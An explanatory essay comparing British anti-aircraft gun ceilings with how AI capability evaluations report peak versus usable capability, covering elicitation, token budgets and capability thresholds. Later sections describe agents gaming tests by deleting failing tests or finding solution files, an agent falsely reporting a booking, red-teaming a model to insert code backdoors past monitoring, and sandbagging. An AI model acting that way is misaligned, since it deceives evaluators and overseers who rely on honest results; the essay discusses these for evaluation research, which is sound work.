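# Maximum and Effective Ceilings: Anti-Aircraft Guns and the Reporting of AI Capability Thresholds

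## Capability tests, thresholds and the choice of figure

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests on new systems, and developers use the results for decisions such as what safeguards a system needs before release. Results depend heavily on conditions such as how long the system may work, how many tries it gets and how skilfully someone has set it up. An evaluator can report the best result possible under favourable conditions or the result to expect under ordinary limits, and the two may differ widely. By the late 1930s the British used a similar pair of figures for anti-aircraft guns. A gun's maximum ceiling was the height a shell would reach if fired vertically, and its effective ceiling was the greatest height at which the gun could engage a target of a stated speed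 for a stated time.

### An agent test from task to score

Many of the systems that evaluators now test are agents. An agent is built around a model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and produces new text in response to what it receives. A model can only produce text on its own, so it needs a scaffold to act. The scaffold is software that supplies tools such as a web browser or a command line, carries out the actions the model chooses, feeds back the results and starts the next step. The same model may do well in one scaffold and badly in another. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore reminds engineers in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a test of an agent tests the model and the scaffold together.

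The same guide describes a task in which a programming agent has to fix a login page that lets people in when they leave the password blank. In such a test, the evaluators put the faulty program on an isolated computer, describe the problem and let the agent work. The agent opens files, edits code, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again. When it stops, a grader, often another program, checks whether the login page now rejects an empty password. The agent's own report is not enough to show that the fix works. In another of Anthropic's examples, a flight-booking agent can say that it has booked a seat when the database holds no reservation.

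A full evaluation repeats this over many tasks. METR, an independent research group, uses more than a hundred, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff first use a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures, such as when a model chooses the right action but writes the command in a form the scaffold cannot read. This is called elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance in a test through prompting, tools, further training or repeated attempts. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists further techniques, such as having the model write several answers and pick the best, or having several copies of it criticise one another. AISI cites research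 in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would.

Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. Evaluators who adjust their prompts using the same questions they later report may produce a setup that works well on those questions and little else. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, counts this among the most common and most consequential mistakes. Its guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), suggests holding back 20–30% of the questions for the final run. The guide also notes that elicitation need not aim at the upper limit of what a model can do. An evaluator who wants to know how a customer-service system will perform in ordinary use still has to eliminate accidental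 failures, but needs a setup like the one customers will use.

To test an agent, METR gives it six independent runs at each task, around a thousand runs in all, because an agent that succeeds on one run may fail on the next. A run ends when the agent finishes or reaches its limit of time or tokens. The token limit, or token budget, is the amount of text the model may read and write in a run. Tokens cost money, so the budget is also roughly a spending limit.

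In one series of hacking tasks, AISI stops the agent at 2.5 million tokens, while on larger simulated networks it has allowed 100 million. AISI acknowledges that the lower cap understates what the models can do. It keeps the cap because the newest models would otherwise solve too many of the tasks for the series to measure their capability, and because a fixed limit lets it compare one model with the next. AISI explains in *More compute, more capability* that if success is still rising with the budget when the test stops, the score is a lower bound on the model's capability.

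After the runs, METR's reviewers look for cheating. An agent can sometimes get credit without doing the work, by deleting a test it would have failed or by finding a solution file left on the machine, and such runs need a new score. The reviewers also check whether the agent ran out of tokens. They can then calculate a success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. METR uses the success rates to derive a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, such as 50%.

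An average success rate conceals whether an agent fails at the same tasks every time. METR ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response by Princeton University researchers to draft guidance from the US standards agency, argues that this pattern matters to anyone who wants to use the agent. A user who knows which tasks an agent fails at can avoid giving it those tasks, but cannot plan in the same way around failures that fall on different tasks each time.

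### Capability thresholds

Companies and governments have tied decisions to these scores. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a company policy or a law requires some action, such as stronger safeguards. By December 2025, twelve developers had published safety policies for their most advanced models, and nine of those policies set capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A European code of practice and a California law call for something similar from developers. A threshold is based on a threat model, which describes who might use an AI system to cause harm, how, and with what resources. One common threat model concerns people with a basic technical education who want to make a biological weapon. The matching threshold is the point at which an AI model would significantly help them.

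When a model crosses a threshold, its developer has to guard the weights more closely and make the model harder for ordinary users to misuse. The weights are the numbers that make up the finished model, and a thief who copies them can run it without the developer's restrictions. If the safeguards are not ready, nine of the twelve policies METR counted provide for holding back the release, and eight provide for halting development. Some companies have revised their terms since then.

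Nobody can test a weapons threshold directly, since that would mean helping a novice to build a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* how its members draw conclusions from safer tests. They may compare a new model with an older one that they already consider safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, it probably adds no danger. They may also ask experts which step amateurs usually fail at (laboratory work, perhaps) and test whether the model can help an amateur complete it. A more demanding method is a simulation in which novices work through a harmless version of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and the evaluators compare how many in each group succeed. In every case someone has to judge how a score bears on the threshold, and to do that they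 need to know the test conditions.

### One success in twenty attempts

Suppose evaluators ask an agent to break into a simulated company network. They give it a very large token budget, and a specialist spends weeks improving its prompts and tools. The agent succeeds in one of twenty attempts.

The agent can carry out the break-in, since it did so in a run whose record shows no cheating. But nobody can rely on it to succeed, because it failed nineteen times with every advantage the evaluators could offer.

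Some arithmetic shows how far apart these truths can pull. Take the chance of success to be 5% on each attempt, and let the attempts be independent of one another. Someone who makes twenty attempts then has a 64% chance of at least one success, and someone who makes sixty has a chance of about 95%. Yet the chance that two attempts in a row both succeed is one in 400. Engineers have a measure for each way of counting. Anthropic defines pass@k as the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k as the chance that all *k* do. For an agent with a 5% success rate:

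pass@k = 1 − 0.95^k  and  pass^k = 0.05^k

As *k* grows, pass@k approaches 1 and pass^k approaches 0. The 5% is itself uncertain, because it comes from a single success in twenty attempts, for which the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to about 25%.

If a report of this test states only that the agent can break into the network, a firm that sells security checks may buy the agent and find that it fails for nearly every client. An official may conclude that any amateur can now carry out such attacks, although the test included a specialist and a budget that few amateurs have. If the report gives only the 5% success rate, the people who defend such networks may relax, although an attacker may need only one success and may be able to pay for sixty attempts. A more exact percentage would not help any of these readers, because each needs to know something different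 about the test conditions.

An attacker gains most from repetition when failures do little harm to later attempts and success is easy to recognise. Someone breaking into a network knows at once when an attempt has worked, but earlier failures may have alerted the defenders. In a laboratory, a person following faulty instructions may lose weeks before the fault shows, and may not recognise it even then.

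A real test result can both understate and overstate a model's capability. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks with a budget of 100 million tokens. The model was still improving at that limit, so its score understated what it could do with a larger budget. But the simulated networks were easier targets because they lacked security features that real ones have, so the score also overstated how well the model would do against a well-defended company. AISI qualified its conclusion accordingly, saying that the model can at least attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone has gained access to the network.

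### Peak capability, usable capability and reference conditions

Peak capability is the best performance an AI system can reach with any feasible effort and resources. Tests can only give a lower bound on it. In the invented example, the single success shows that the system is capable of a break-in, and a better scaffold or a larger budget might show that it is capable of more.

Usable capability is what an AI system achieves under stated reference conditions, which are the user, task, budget, success rate and surroundings. A figure for usable capability means little unless the evaluator states these conditions. For the break-in, they might be a computer-science graduate with no security training, a network with working alarms, $500 worth of tokens, and success in nine attempts out of ten. A system has one peak capability at any given time, but a different usable capability for every set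 of reference conditions. As AISI points out, malicious users vary in their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power, so an amateur and a well-funded group may get very different performance from the same model.

An AI model's peak capability corresponds to a gun's maximum ceiling, and its usable capability corresponds to the gun's effective ceiling. The effective ceiling drops against a faster aircraft, although the shells fly as high as before. The comparison is an analytical tool, and no published evaluation standard appears to use the gun terms.

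Evaluators draw parts of this distinction in other words. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends average accuracy for questions about typical performance and worst-case statistics for questions about risk. The Princeton University researchers treat capability and reliability as separate properties and say evaluators should report both. In their view, an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work, but not to work alone. Usable capability involves more than reliability, however, because even a system that succeeds every time is of no use to someone who cannot afford to run it or does not know how to set it up.

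## How the British defined the ceiling of an anti-aircraft gun

A heavy anti-aircraft gun of the 1930s could bring down an aircraft without a direct hit. Its shell carried explosive and a fuze, a timer that burst the shell a set number of seconds after firing. The crew tried to place the burst close enough for the fragments to damage the aircraft. Because the shell took so long to climb, they had to aim where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived. A mechanical computer called a predictor calculated that point. Its operators tracked the aircraft and entered its height and range, and the predictor sent a bearing, an elevation and a fuze setting to dials on the guns.

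Britain's standard heavy anti-aircraft gun of the Second World War was the 3.7-inch, named for its bore width. The article *Ordnance, QF, 3.7in Gun* on the History of War website gives it a maximum ceiling of 41,000 feet and, for the late 1930s, an effective ceiling of 23,500 feet. An aircraft at 35,000 feet was therefore below the gun's maximum ceiling but more than two miles above its effective ceiling.

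### The maximum ceiling

The maximum ceiling is based on a vertical shot, which few crews could fire. The British 3.7-inch and 4.5-inch guns could be raised to at most 80 degrees, and the 88 mm, Germany's standard heavy anti-aircraft gun, to 85. Britain's old 3-inch gun could point straight up, but an aircraft is directly overhead only for an instant.

The fuze might also burst the shell before it reached its maximum ceiling. Early 3.7-inch shells had the No. 199 fuze, in which powder burned for at most 30 seconds, and a shell needs longer than that to climb 41,000 feet. Without air resistance, the last 14,500 feet alone would take 30 seconds, because the shell moves slowly near the top. The 26,500 feet below that would take another ten seconds even at the full muzzle velocity of 2,600 feet per second.

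A longer-running fuze would not have removed the delay. In 40 seconds an aircraft at 400 mph covers almost four and a half miles, and the crew would have had to predict its position that far ahead. Any change of course, speed or height after they fired would spoil the shot. British gunnery between the wars was based on the assumption that the target would keep all three constant.

Near its maximum ceiling, an anti-aircraft gun can reach only a small patch of sky, which an aircraft soon crosses, so there was little chance of a second shot. According to *German Antiaircraft Ceilings* (1943), an article in the US War Department bulletin Tactical and Technical Trends, a German heavy gun could get only one round to such a height while the aircraft was in range. *German Antiaircraft Artillery* (1943), a handbook by the department's Military Intelligence Service, gives the 88 mm a practical rate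 of fire of 12 to 15 rounds a minute, or one every four to five seconds.

The maximum ceiling has the advantage of depending only on the gun and its ammunition. It does not vary with the aircraft, the predictor or the crew's skill, so it is convenient for comparing guns. It remained in use as a second figure beside the effective ceiling. For the 4.5-inch gun, History of War's *Ordnance, QF 4.5in Gun Mark II (Anti-Aircraft)* lists a maximum ceiling of 44,000 feet and an effective ceiling of 34,500 feet.

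### The definition of the late 1930s

The British defined the effective ceiling as the greatest height at which a gun's crew could engage an aircraft for 20 seconds before the barrel reached an elevation of 70 degrees, assuming the aircraft flew straight towards the gun at 400 mph. This wording comes from later histories, notably Ian Hogg's work on the artillery of the Second World War. It is uncertain which War Office manual first contained it. Some accounts date it to the late 1930s and others to the start of the war.

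The 400 mph is the speed of the target, which is much faster than the German bombers of 1940 flew. It is also a speed that Predictor No. 2, which the army had from 1937, could follow at 25,000 feet. The planners may have wanted a figure that would still apply to the next generation of bombers.

The 20 seconds is the length of the engagement, and in practice it limits how many shells can be fired, much as a token budget limits an AI agent in a test. When the 3.7-inch gun was new, its crew set the fuze and loaded the shell by hand, and fired eight rounds a minute, or one every seven and a half seconds. In 20 seconds a gun could fire three rounds, and a four-gun site could fire twelve.

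The engagement ends when the gun reaches an elevation of 70 degrees. The 3.7-inch gun could elevate to 80 degrees, but an aircraft passing almost overhead is hard to follow, which is a likely reason for the lower limit. The aircraft's bearing from the gun changes by nearly 180 degrees in a short time, and the 3.7-inch gun needed about 20 seconds to turn that far.

The definition's most generous assumption is that the aircraft flies straight at the gun. Such an aircraft stays within reach for longer than one crossing to the side, and its bearing hardly changes. Tactical and Technical Trends notes that its own diagrams of the zones in which German guns could engage also assume a direct approach, and that the zones are smaller on any other course. The definition is realistic about speed and time, but it sets no standard of accuracy. "Engage" means to fire shells that can reach the aircraft,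 whether or not any of them bursts close enough to do harm.

### Why a faster aircraft lowers the ceiling

Tactical and Technical Trends applied the British rule to German guns but used a target speed of 300 mph, which gave the 88 mm an effective ceiling of 26,250 feet. From this figure we can estimate how far away the first shell had to burst, and then what the ceiling would have been against a faster aircraft.

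Let *H* be the effective ceiling, *v* the speed of the aircraft, *t* the length of the engagement and *R* the straight-line distance from the gun to the first burst. At the last burst the aircraft is 70 degrees above the horizon, so its horizontal distance from the gun is *H* divided by the tangent of 70 degrees, or about 0.364*H*. At the first burst it was further out by the distance it has since flown, *vt*. Pythagoras's theorem then gives:

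R² = H² + (0.364H + vt)²

An aircraft at 300 mph covers 440 feet a second, or 8,800 feet in 20 seconds. If *H* is 26,250 feet, the aircraft's horizontal distance from the gun is about 18,350 feet at the first burst and 9,550 feet at the last. *R* is then about 32,000 feet, just over six miles.

If the reach stays the same but the speed rises to 400 mph, the aircraft covers about 11,700 feet in 20 seconds. The first burst then has to be further out horizontally to give the crew the full 20 seconds. With the reach fixed, this is possible only if the aircraft flies lower. The equation gives an effective ceiling of about 24,500 feet, which is 1,750 feet lower than at the slower speed, although the gun has not changed.

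| Speed of aircraft | Distance flown in 20 seconds | Effective ceiling of the 88 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 200 mph | 5,900 ft | 27,800 ft |
| 300 mph | 8,800 ft | 26,250 ft |
| 400 mph | 11,700 ft | 24,500 ft |
| 500 mph | 14,700 ft | 22,500 ft |

Speed and time enter the equation only as a product, so a longer engagement has the same effect as a faster aircraft. If the rule required 30 seconds of fire at 300 mph, the 88 mm's ceiling would be about 23,500 feet. If it required only a single burst at 70 degrees, the ceiling would be about 30,100 feet, so requiring 20 seconds of fire lowers it by nearly 4,000 feet.

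One simplification in these figures is that the last shell bursts at 70 degrees. In the American version of the rule, 70 degrees is the angle of the barrel when the last round leaves it. The shell bursts at a lower angle because it falls away from the line of the barrel as it flies. If the last burst is at 63 degrees, the first burst moves out to about 34,400 feet, but the ceiling at 400 mph changes by less than 100 feet.

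It matters more that the calculation measures the 20 seconds from the first burst to the last. The first shell has further to go than the last and takes longer to get there, so a gun that fires for 20 seconds produces bursts over a somewhat shorter period. If that period is 15 seconds, the ceiling at 400 mph is about 25,100 feet, and the loss is nearer 1,200 feet than 1,750. The gun's reach also varies slightly, because the distance a shell travels in a given time depends on how steeply it climbs. The direction of the effect is certain, but the estimate of its size is accurate only to within several hundred feet.

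The calculation also allows a fairer comparison between the German 88 mm and the British 3.7-inch gun of the late 1930s. Their published ceilings are 26,250 and 23,500 feet, but the German figure is for a target flying at 300 mph and the British figure is for one at 400 mph. At 400 mph, the 88 mm's ceiling falls to roughly 24,500 feet, which cuts its lead from 2,750 feet to about 1,000.

### Fuzes and predictors

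History of War records that the 3.7-inch gun's effective ceiling, still measured against a target flying at 400 mph, rose above 23,500 feet as the army improved the equipment around the gun.

| Equipment | Effective ceiling | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No. 199 fuze (30 seconds) | 23,500 ft | |
| No. 208 fuze (43 seconds) | 24,600 ft | 1,100 ft |
| No. 208 fuze, Predictor No. 2 | 25,300 ft | 700 ft |
| No. 208 fuze, improved predictor | 29,400 ft | 4,100 ft |
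| No. 208 fuze, electronic Predictor No. 11 | 32,000 ft | 2,600 ft |

The fuze had limited the gun. When it passed its acceptance tests in 1936, the clockwork fuze its designers had counted on was still years from production, so the army had to use the powder-burning No. 199. The No. 208 ran 13 seconds longer but added only 1,100 feet to the effective ceiling. Better predictors added another 7,400 feet. The effective ceiling therefore rose from 57% to 78% of the maximum, which stayed at 41,000 feet.

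A predictor could make so much difference because the crew had to start work long before the first shell burst. For the gun of the late 1930s and an aircraft flying at 23,500 feet and 400 mph, the equation above puts the first burst about 31,000 feet from the gun. If that shell uses the full 30 seconds of its fuze, the aircraft is 17,600 feet further out when the gun fires, more than eight miles from the gun in a straight line. By then the crew must have found it, measured its height and range, and tracked it long enough to calculate its course. A predictor that can calculate the course sooner, or for a more distant aircraft, lets them open fire earlier. History of War does not explain why each new model raised the ceiling, but this is probably a large part of the reason.

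### The requirement of January 1941

By 1941 German aircraft were beginning to outclass the 3.7-inch gun. According to History of War's *Ordnance, QF, 3.7in Gun Mark 6*, the War Office asked that January for a new gun that could send a shell to 50,000 feet in 30 seconds. The crew also had to be able to fire three rounds and load a fourth within 20 seconds.

Both conditions set a time limit. A shell that only just reached 50,000 feet at the top of its climb would have met a requirement for maximum ceiling, but it would have arrived far too late to meet the first condition. To get there in 30 seconds, a shell has to climb at an average of nearly 1,700 feet a second. The second condition required a set number of shells to be fired in the 20 seconds used to define the effective ceiling. That is about nine rounds a minute, a little faster than a crew could load the early 3.7-inch gun by hand.

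The quickest solution was to line the barrel of a 4.5-inch gun down to 3.7 inches and keep the larger gun's propellant charge. An experimental version, the Mark 5, went to trials in the autumn of 1942. The charge raised the ceiling as intended, but it caused so much wear that the army would have had to replace the barrel after almost every raid. Neither ceiling measures barrel wear, so the Mark 5 would have looked like a success on height alone.

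Colonel Probert of the Armaments Research Department solved the problem with rifling grooves that grew shallower along the barrel and vanished before the muzzle, and a new shell to suit them. The resulting gun, the Mark 6, had a muzzle velocity of 3,470 feet per second, a maximum ceiling of 59,300 feet and an effective ceiling of 45,000 feet. It was too heavy for anything but a fixed mounting. A despatch by General Frederick Pile, who commanded Britain's anti-aircraft guns throughout the war, lists 149 Mark 6 guns in service in June 1944 (The London Gazette, 1947).

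### Advice to aircrews in 1943

Tactical and Technical Trends published its article in May 1943 to help airmen judge their chances over enemy territory, and it gave both the maximum and effective ceilings of enemy guns. The effective ceiling mattered for a prolonged engagement. Recent evidence supported the calculation, since the 88 mm seemed to have great difficulty with aircraft at about 26,000 feet.

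According to the article, an airman above that height could still be hit, though at the maximum ceiling the chance was "extremely small". The Military Intelligence Service handbook gives the 88 mm gun a maximum ceiling of 35,700 feet. A crew at 30,000 feet was therefore beyond the reach of sustained fire but could still be hit by a single well-placed shell.

German gunners shot best well below the effective ceiling. At the ceiling, according to the article, their fire was likely to be "only relatively accurate". Heavy guns were at their best against visible aircraft between 4,000 and 10,000 feet, or up to 14,000 feet against formations, which was little more than half the effective ceiling. Against unseen aircraft, the best heights were 6,000 to 12,000 feet.

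There had been reports of accurate fire at considerable heights, where formations had held the same course and height for too long and the gunners had had ample time to prepare. The maximum height at which an 88 mm could fire accurately therefore depended partly on how the target aircraft were flown.

### Ceilings without definitions

Three months earlier, a Military Intelligence Service table had listed an "effective ceiling" of 34,770 feet for the same 88 mm gun. That is over 8,500 feet above the figure in the May article and only 930 feet below the gun's maximum. The table does not define the term for heavy guns. Under the rule used in May, a ceiling of 34,770 feet would put the first burst about 41,000 feet from the gun instead of 32,000. The term must therefore mean something else in the table, perhaps the greatest height at which a shell could burst at all.

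The definition even changes within a single row of the table, so an airman who read across it would have been comparing different quantities. For the German 20 mm gun, the "effective ceiling" of 7,215 feet is the height at which its tracer shell destroyed itself, six seconds after firing. That limit is sensible for a light gun, whose crew corrected their aim by watching the tracer, but it isn't based on 20 seconds of fire at an approaching aircraft.

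Accounts of British guns show the same confusion. The first specification for the 3.7-inch gun, in 1928, called for a "ceiling" of 28,000 feet, and a later one raised this to 35,000. Accounts of the finished gun give its ceiling variously as 23,500, 25,000, 30,000, 32,000 and 41,000 feet. Some of these figures are maximum ceilings, some are effective ceilings with a particular fuze and predictor, and some are undefined. The Mark 6's effective ceiling of 45,000 feet is sometimes given simply as its ceiling, and estimates of its maximum ceiling range from about 50,000 to 59,300 feet.

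With its original light shell, the older 3-inch gun had a maximum ceiling of 23,500 feet, the same as the effective ceiling of the 3.7-inch gun in the late 1930s. If a list gave both figures in one column headed "ceiling", a reader could conclude that the army had gained nothing since 1914. The comparable figure for the 3-inch gun, its effective ceiling, was 16,000 to 18,000 feet, depending on the account.

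Ceilings can be hard to compare even when the definition is clear. The 4.5-inch gun's ceiling of 34,500 feet is 11,000 feet above the late-1930s figure for the 3.7-inch gun but only 2,500 feet above the late-war one. History of War does not give the fuze or predictor behind the 4.5-inch figure, so it is hard to tell how much of the 11,000-foot difference came from the larger gun.

### Rounds fired per aircraft

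A gun could meet every condition for its effective ceiling and still miss with nearly every round. The 6th Anti-Aircraft Division's *Some Problems and Achievements of Anti-Aircraft Gunnery during the Battle of Britain* (1941) reports how many rounds its heavy guns fired for each aircraft they claimed to have destroyed. The division defended much of south-east England outside London. In the first fourteen months of the war, its guns fired 298 rounds per claimed aircraft when the gunners could see the target, and 2,444 when they could not see it or fired a barrage into a block of sky. The second figure is about eight times the first, although the guns' effective ceilings were the same in both cases.

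In a 20-second engagement, four hand-loaded guns would fire about twelve rounds. At 298 rounds per claim, they would need some 25 such engagements to claim one aircraft, or about 200 against unseen targets. They would probably have needed even more at the effective ceiling, because the division's averages include targets at all heights. An AI evaluator would call this a low success rate, but the definition of the effective ceiling sets no minimum success rate.

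An average can also hide very good shooting. On 8 September 1940, fifteen German bombers in close formation approached a gun site south of the Thames at 15,000 feet. By the division's account, the opening salvo from four 3.7-inch guns brought down the three leading aircraft, and the others turned back in disorder. The formation was in view of the guns and well below their effective ceiling.

*The Defence of the United Kingdom* (Collier, 1957), the official history that reprints the division's report, compares British claims of aircraft destroyed with the loss records that the German air force kept for its own use. Claims were often accurate or modest in quiet periods but nearly always too high in busy ones, sometimes grossly. German records rarely distinguish aircraft lost to guns from those lost in other ways, so nobody knows how many the guns destroyed. If half of the claims were wrong,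 the guns fired about 600 rounds, rather than 298, for each visible aircraft they destroyed.

The night bombers of 1940 were harder still to hit. Across Britain's Anti-Aircraft Command, guns of all sizes fired 232 rounds per claim in August and 1,798 in September, when the heavy night raids on London began. History of War gives a figure of 18,500 shots per aircraft for the night raids of 1940. This is more than seven times the division's figure for unseen targets, and the two were probably counted differently.

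By 1944–45 the guns needed only about 150 shots to bring down a V-1 flying bomb. The gunners had much better equipment by then, including radar and a fuze that burst the shell when it detected the target nearby. The V-1 was also an easier target in one respect, because it had no pilot and flew straight at a steady speed, much like the imaginary aircraft in the definition, while a bomber's crew could take avoiding action.

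The definition does not include rate of fire either. History of War describes a machine, introduced in 1942, that set the fuze and helped to load the shell, raising the 3.7-inch gun's rate from 8 rounds a minute to 19. A gun could then fire seven rounds in 20 seconds instead of three, but its effective ceiling did not change. Pile, in his despatch in The London Gazette, credits the later fuze-setting machines with an increase of "over 250 per cent". That fits the other figures only if he meant that the new rate was about two and a half times the old one.

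For some purposes a gun with a lower ceiling was the better choice. When the 3.7-inch gun was new, a British commander-in-chief argued that it should make up no more than a third of the heavy anti-aircraft guns in the areas held by his army corps. Most aircraft attacking troops would have to fly well below the 3-inch gun's ceiling. The 3-inch, an older gun, also fired faster, turned faster and was much easier to move. He still wanted some 3.7-inch guns for use against reconnaissance aircraft that flew too high for the 3-inch.

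The number of rounds fired per aircraft destroyed understates the guns' usefulness, because they often helped the defence without destroying anything. The 6th Anti-Aircraft Division reported that bombers under heavy fire first climbed while holding their course, then spread out, and finally scattered in different directions, which gave British fighters their best chance to attack. In two raids on the airfield at Hornchurch, anti-aircraft fire broke up the formation while British fighters were refuelling on the ground, and the bombs did no damage to the buildings or aircraft there. Shell bursts also showed fighter pilots where the enemy was.

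Collier notes that knowing that guns defended a target was enough to keep all but the boldest bomber crews at relatively safe heights, where they found it harder to bomb accurately. Bombers making high-level attacks in 1940 generally flew at between 16,000 and 20,000 feet, which was around the limit of the 3-inch gun but still several thousand feet below the effective ceiling of the 3.7-inch.

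## How peak AI performance is sought, and why it is never fully known

An engineer can calculate a gun's maximum ceiling before anyone fires it. In a vacuum, a shell that left the muzzle at 2,600 feet per second would climb to about 105,000 feet. Air resistance reduces that to the 41,000 feet given for the 3.7-inch gun. The reduction depends on the shell's weight and shape and the density of the air, all of which an engineer can measure. Test firings can confirm the figure, and a more skilled crew cannot make the same gun send the same shell much higher.

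No such calculation exists for an AI model. Its developer can inspect every weight, but nobody can work out from the weights whether the model can break into a network. Evaluators can only search for its peak capability by setting it tasks, and they never know whether somebody else will later find a setup that gets better results.

### The search, step by step

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators start by dividing their tasks into three sets with no overlap: two to five tasks for experimenting by hand, 70–80% of the total for tuning the setup, and the rest for the final test. AISI's protocol also calls for a baseline for comparing later results, and a small pilot study before the main experiment.

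Evaluators use the first few tasks to look for faults in the setup. For example, the company serving the model may be running a compressed or misconfigured copy, so the Network suggests comparing early scores with the developer's published scores.

Evaluators then have to decide which of the model's failures should count against it. In 2024 METR published example guidelines that sort failures by how easily someone could fix them.

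| Failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off the end of the instructions | Fixes it, even during the final test |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Tries to fix it on the practice tasks, but lets it stand in the final test |
| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, and hurrying it would hurt it on other tasks | Treats it as spurious, or fixes it on the practice tasks only |

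METR counted ethical refusals as spurious failures because a little further training would probably remove them. That makes sense if the threat model includes someone who steals the weights and retrains the model. But a refusal is a real obstacle for someone who can reach the model only through the developer's website. METR described its recommendations as "reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation using them.

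Once they have dealt with the spurious failures, evaluators try to improve the setup on the tuning tasks. They reword the prompt, ask the model to plan and to reason step by step, rebuild the scaffold or allow more attempts. In its checklist, AISI asks researchers to try every prompting technique that might help and to make sure the model uses its tools properly.

Further training changes the model's weights themselves. In its guidelines, METR asked for at least basic training in following instructions and using tools. A second reason it gave for active elicitation is that an outside evaluator may suspect that a developer has adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of its underlying ability.

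Evaluators cannot search for a model's peak performance indefinitely. Under METR's guidelines, they could stop once they had dealt with every major type of failure, or once they had fixed the five most important types and new ones were appearing. These rules limit the work but do not ensure that the model is near its peak. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and asks its researchers to report what failed as well as what worked, so that colleagues do not repeat failed attempts.

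Keeping the final tasks separate also guards against luck, because tuning picks out lucky setups along with good ones. Suppose evaluators try twenty setups on 50 questions, and every setup has a true success rate of 50%. If luck varies independently between setups, the best will score about 63%. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) reports results on eight benchmarks after an automated search that scored each setup on 50 questions. On three benchmarks, the setup that did best in the search lost more than ten percentage points on held-out questions. On the other five, it lost less than four points or improved.

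METR also asked evaluators to declare, at the end, that they knew of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, a second team would then try to beat that result.

### What a success proves and a failure does not

One genuine success, such as the one in the simulated break-in, proves that a model has an ability. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the evaluators have not found the setup that brings it out.

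Let *C* be all the setups that anyone could feasibly build for a model, *T* the ones the evaluators tried, and *s(c)* the model's true success rate with setup *c*. Since *T* is part of *C*:

highest s(c) in T ≤ highest s(c) in C

The right-hand side is the model's peak capability on the task, and a test can only estimate the left-hand side. The two sides are equal if the evaluators tried the best setup, but evaluators cannot know whether they did.

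More attempts do not close this gap. If an agent fails all sixty attempts, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 5%, but only for the prompt, scaffold and budget tested. Another prompt might work every time, and AISI has shown that raising the compute limit alone can change the result.

### From a test score to an upper bound

A developer that wants to show a model is below a capability threshold needs evidence of what the model will *not* do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a paper from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, accordingly defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment.

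This is compatible with the inequality above, because the bound applies to one deployment and not to everything the model could ever do. A test can fall short of a model's peak and still exceed anything its actual users will achieve:

usable capability in deployment ≤ tested performance ≤ peak capability

The second inequality follows logically if the score is not inflated, but the first depends on assumptions about the users, the tasks and the model.

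Redwood Research illustrates the method with a company whose AI model writes code and might insert backdoors, which are hidden flaws that let someone in later. The company chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors per month. It then builds test problems in which the model has to insert backdoors despite monitoring. A "red team", which plays the adversary, prompts the model to make the strongest attacks it can. The company uses the results to estimate how many backdoors the model might insert in real use.

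If the danger comes from people who misuse a model, the red team has to be at least as capable as they are. Redwood Research imagines a team of a hundred full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists likely to use the model. No company can match everyone who works on openly available models, and those people keep publishing better scaffolds and training methods. A developer that keeps the weights secure can repeat the test as methods improve, and tighten its safeguards if the results get worse. It can no longer withdraw the model once the weights are published or stolen.

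The test problems also have to resemble the real task, or at least include its easier parts, because a model that cannot do those parts probably cannot do the whole. If the test is harder than the real task in a way the designers overlooked, a low score is only weak evidence that the model cannot do the real task.

The hardest assumption to check is that the model performs as well in the test as it will in use. Redwood Research lists several reasons it might not. A model may have learned to avoid harmful tasks, or to imitate what a human would write even when it could do better. It may also underperform on purpose to appear safe, which researchers call sandbagging.

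Developers often test a version of the model that they have trained to comply with every request. This probably removes an aversion to harm, because the aversion will show up during that training too. It may not remove sandbagging if the model sandbags on only a few important tasks. The developer can then train the model on the dangerous task itself, but that introduces further assumptions:

- **The training tasks bring out the same sandbagging as the test tasks.** Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, and trains on five and tests on five. If the model sandbags only when asked to collude with another AI system, and that task is in the test half, the training never touches the problem.
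- **The training rewards the model's best work.** Human graders may not recognise it, and human examples may teach a worse method. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do, so a model that learned to work like the experts might do worse.
- **The training has enough to work on.** Human demonstrations are expensive. When a model learns by trial and error instead, the training can reinforce only the strategies it tries, and a sandbagging model might avoid trying the good ones.

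Redwood Research considers the best evidence to be a trial on models with a known hidden ability. Researchers train a model to underperform, apply the elicitation method and see whether the ability comes back. Such a trial can show only that elicitation restores performance to a level someone has already observed, not whether the model has abilities nobody has seen.

### Trials with models built to underperform

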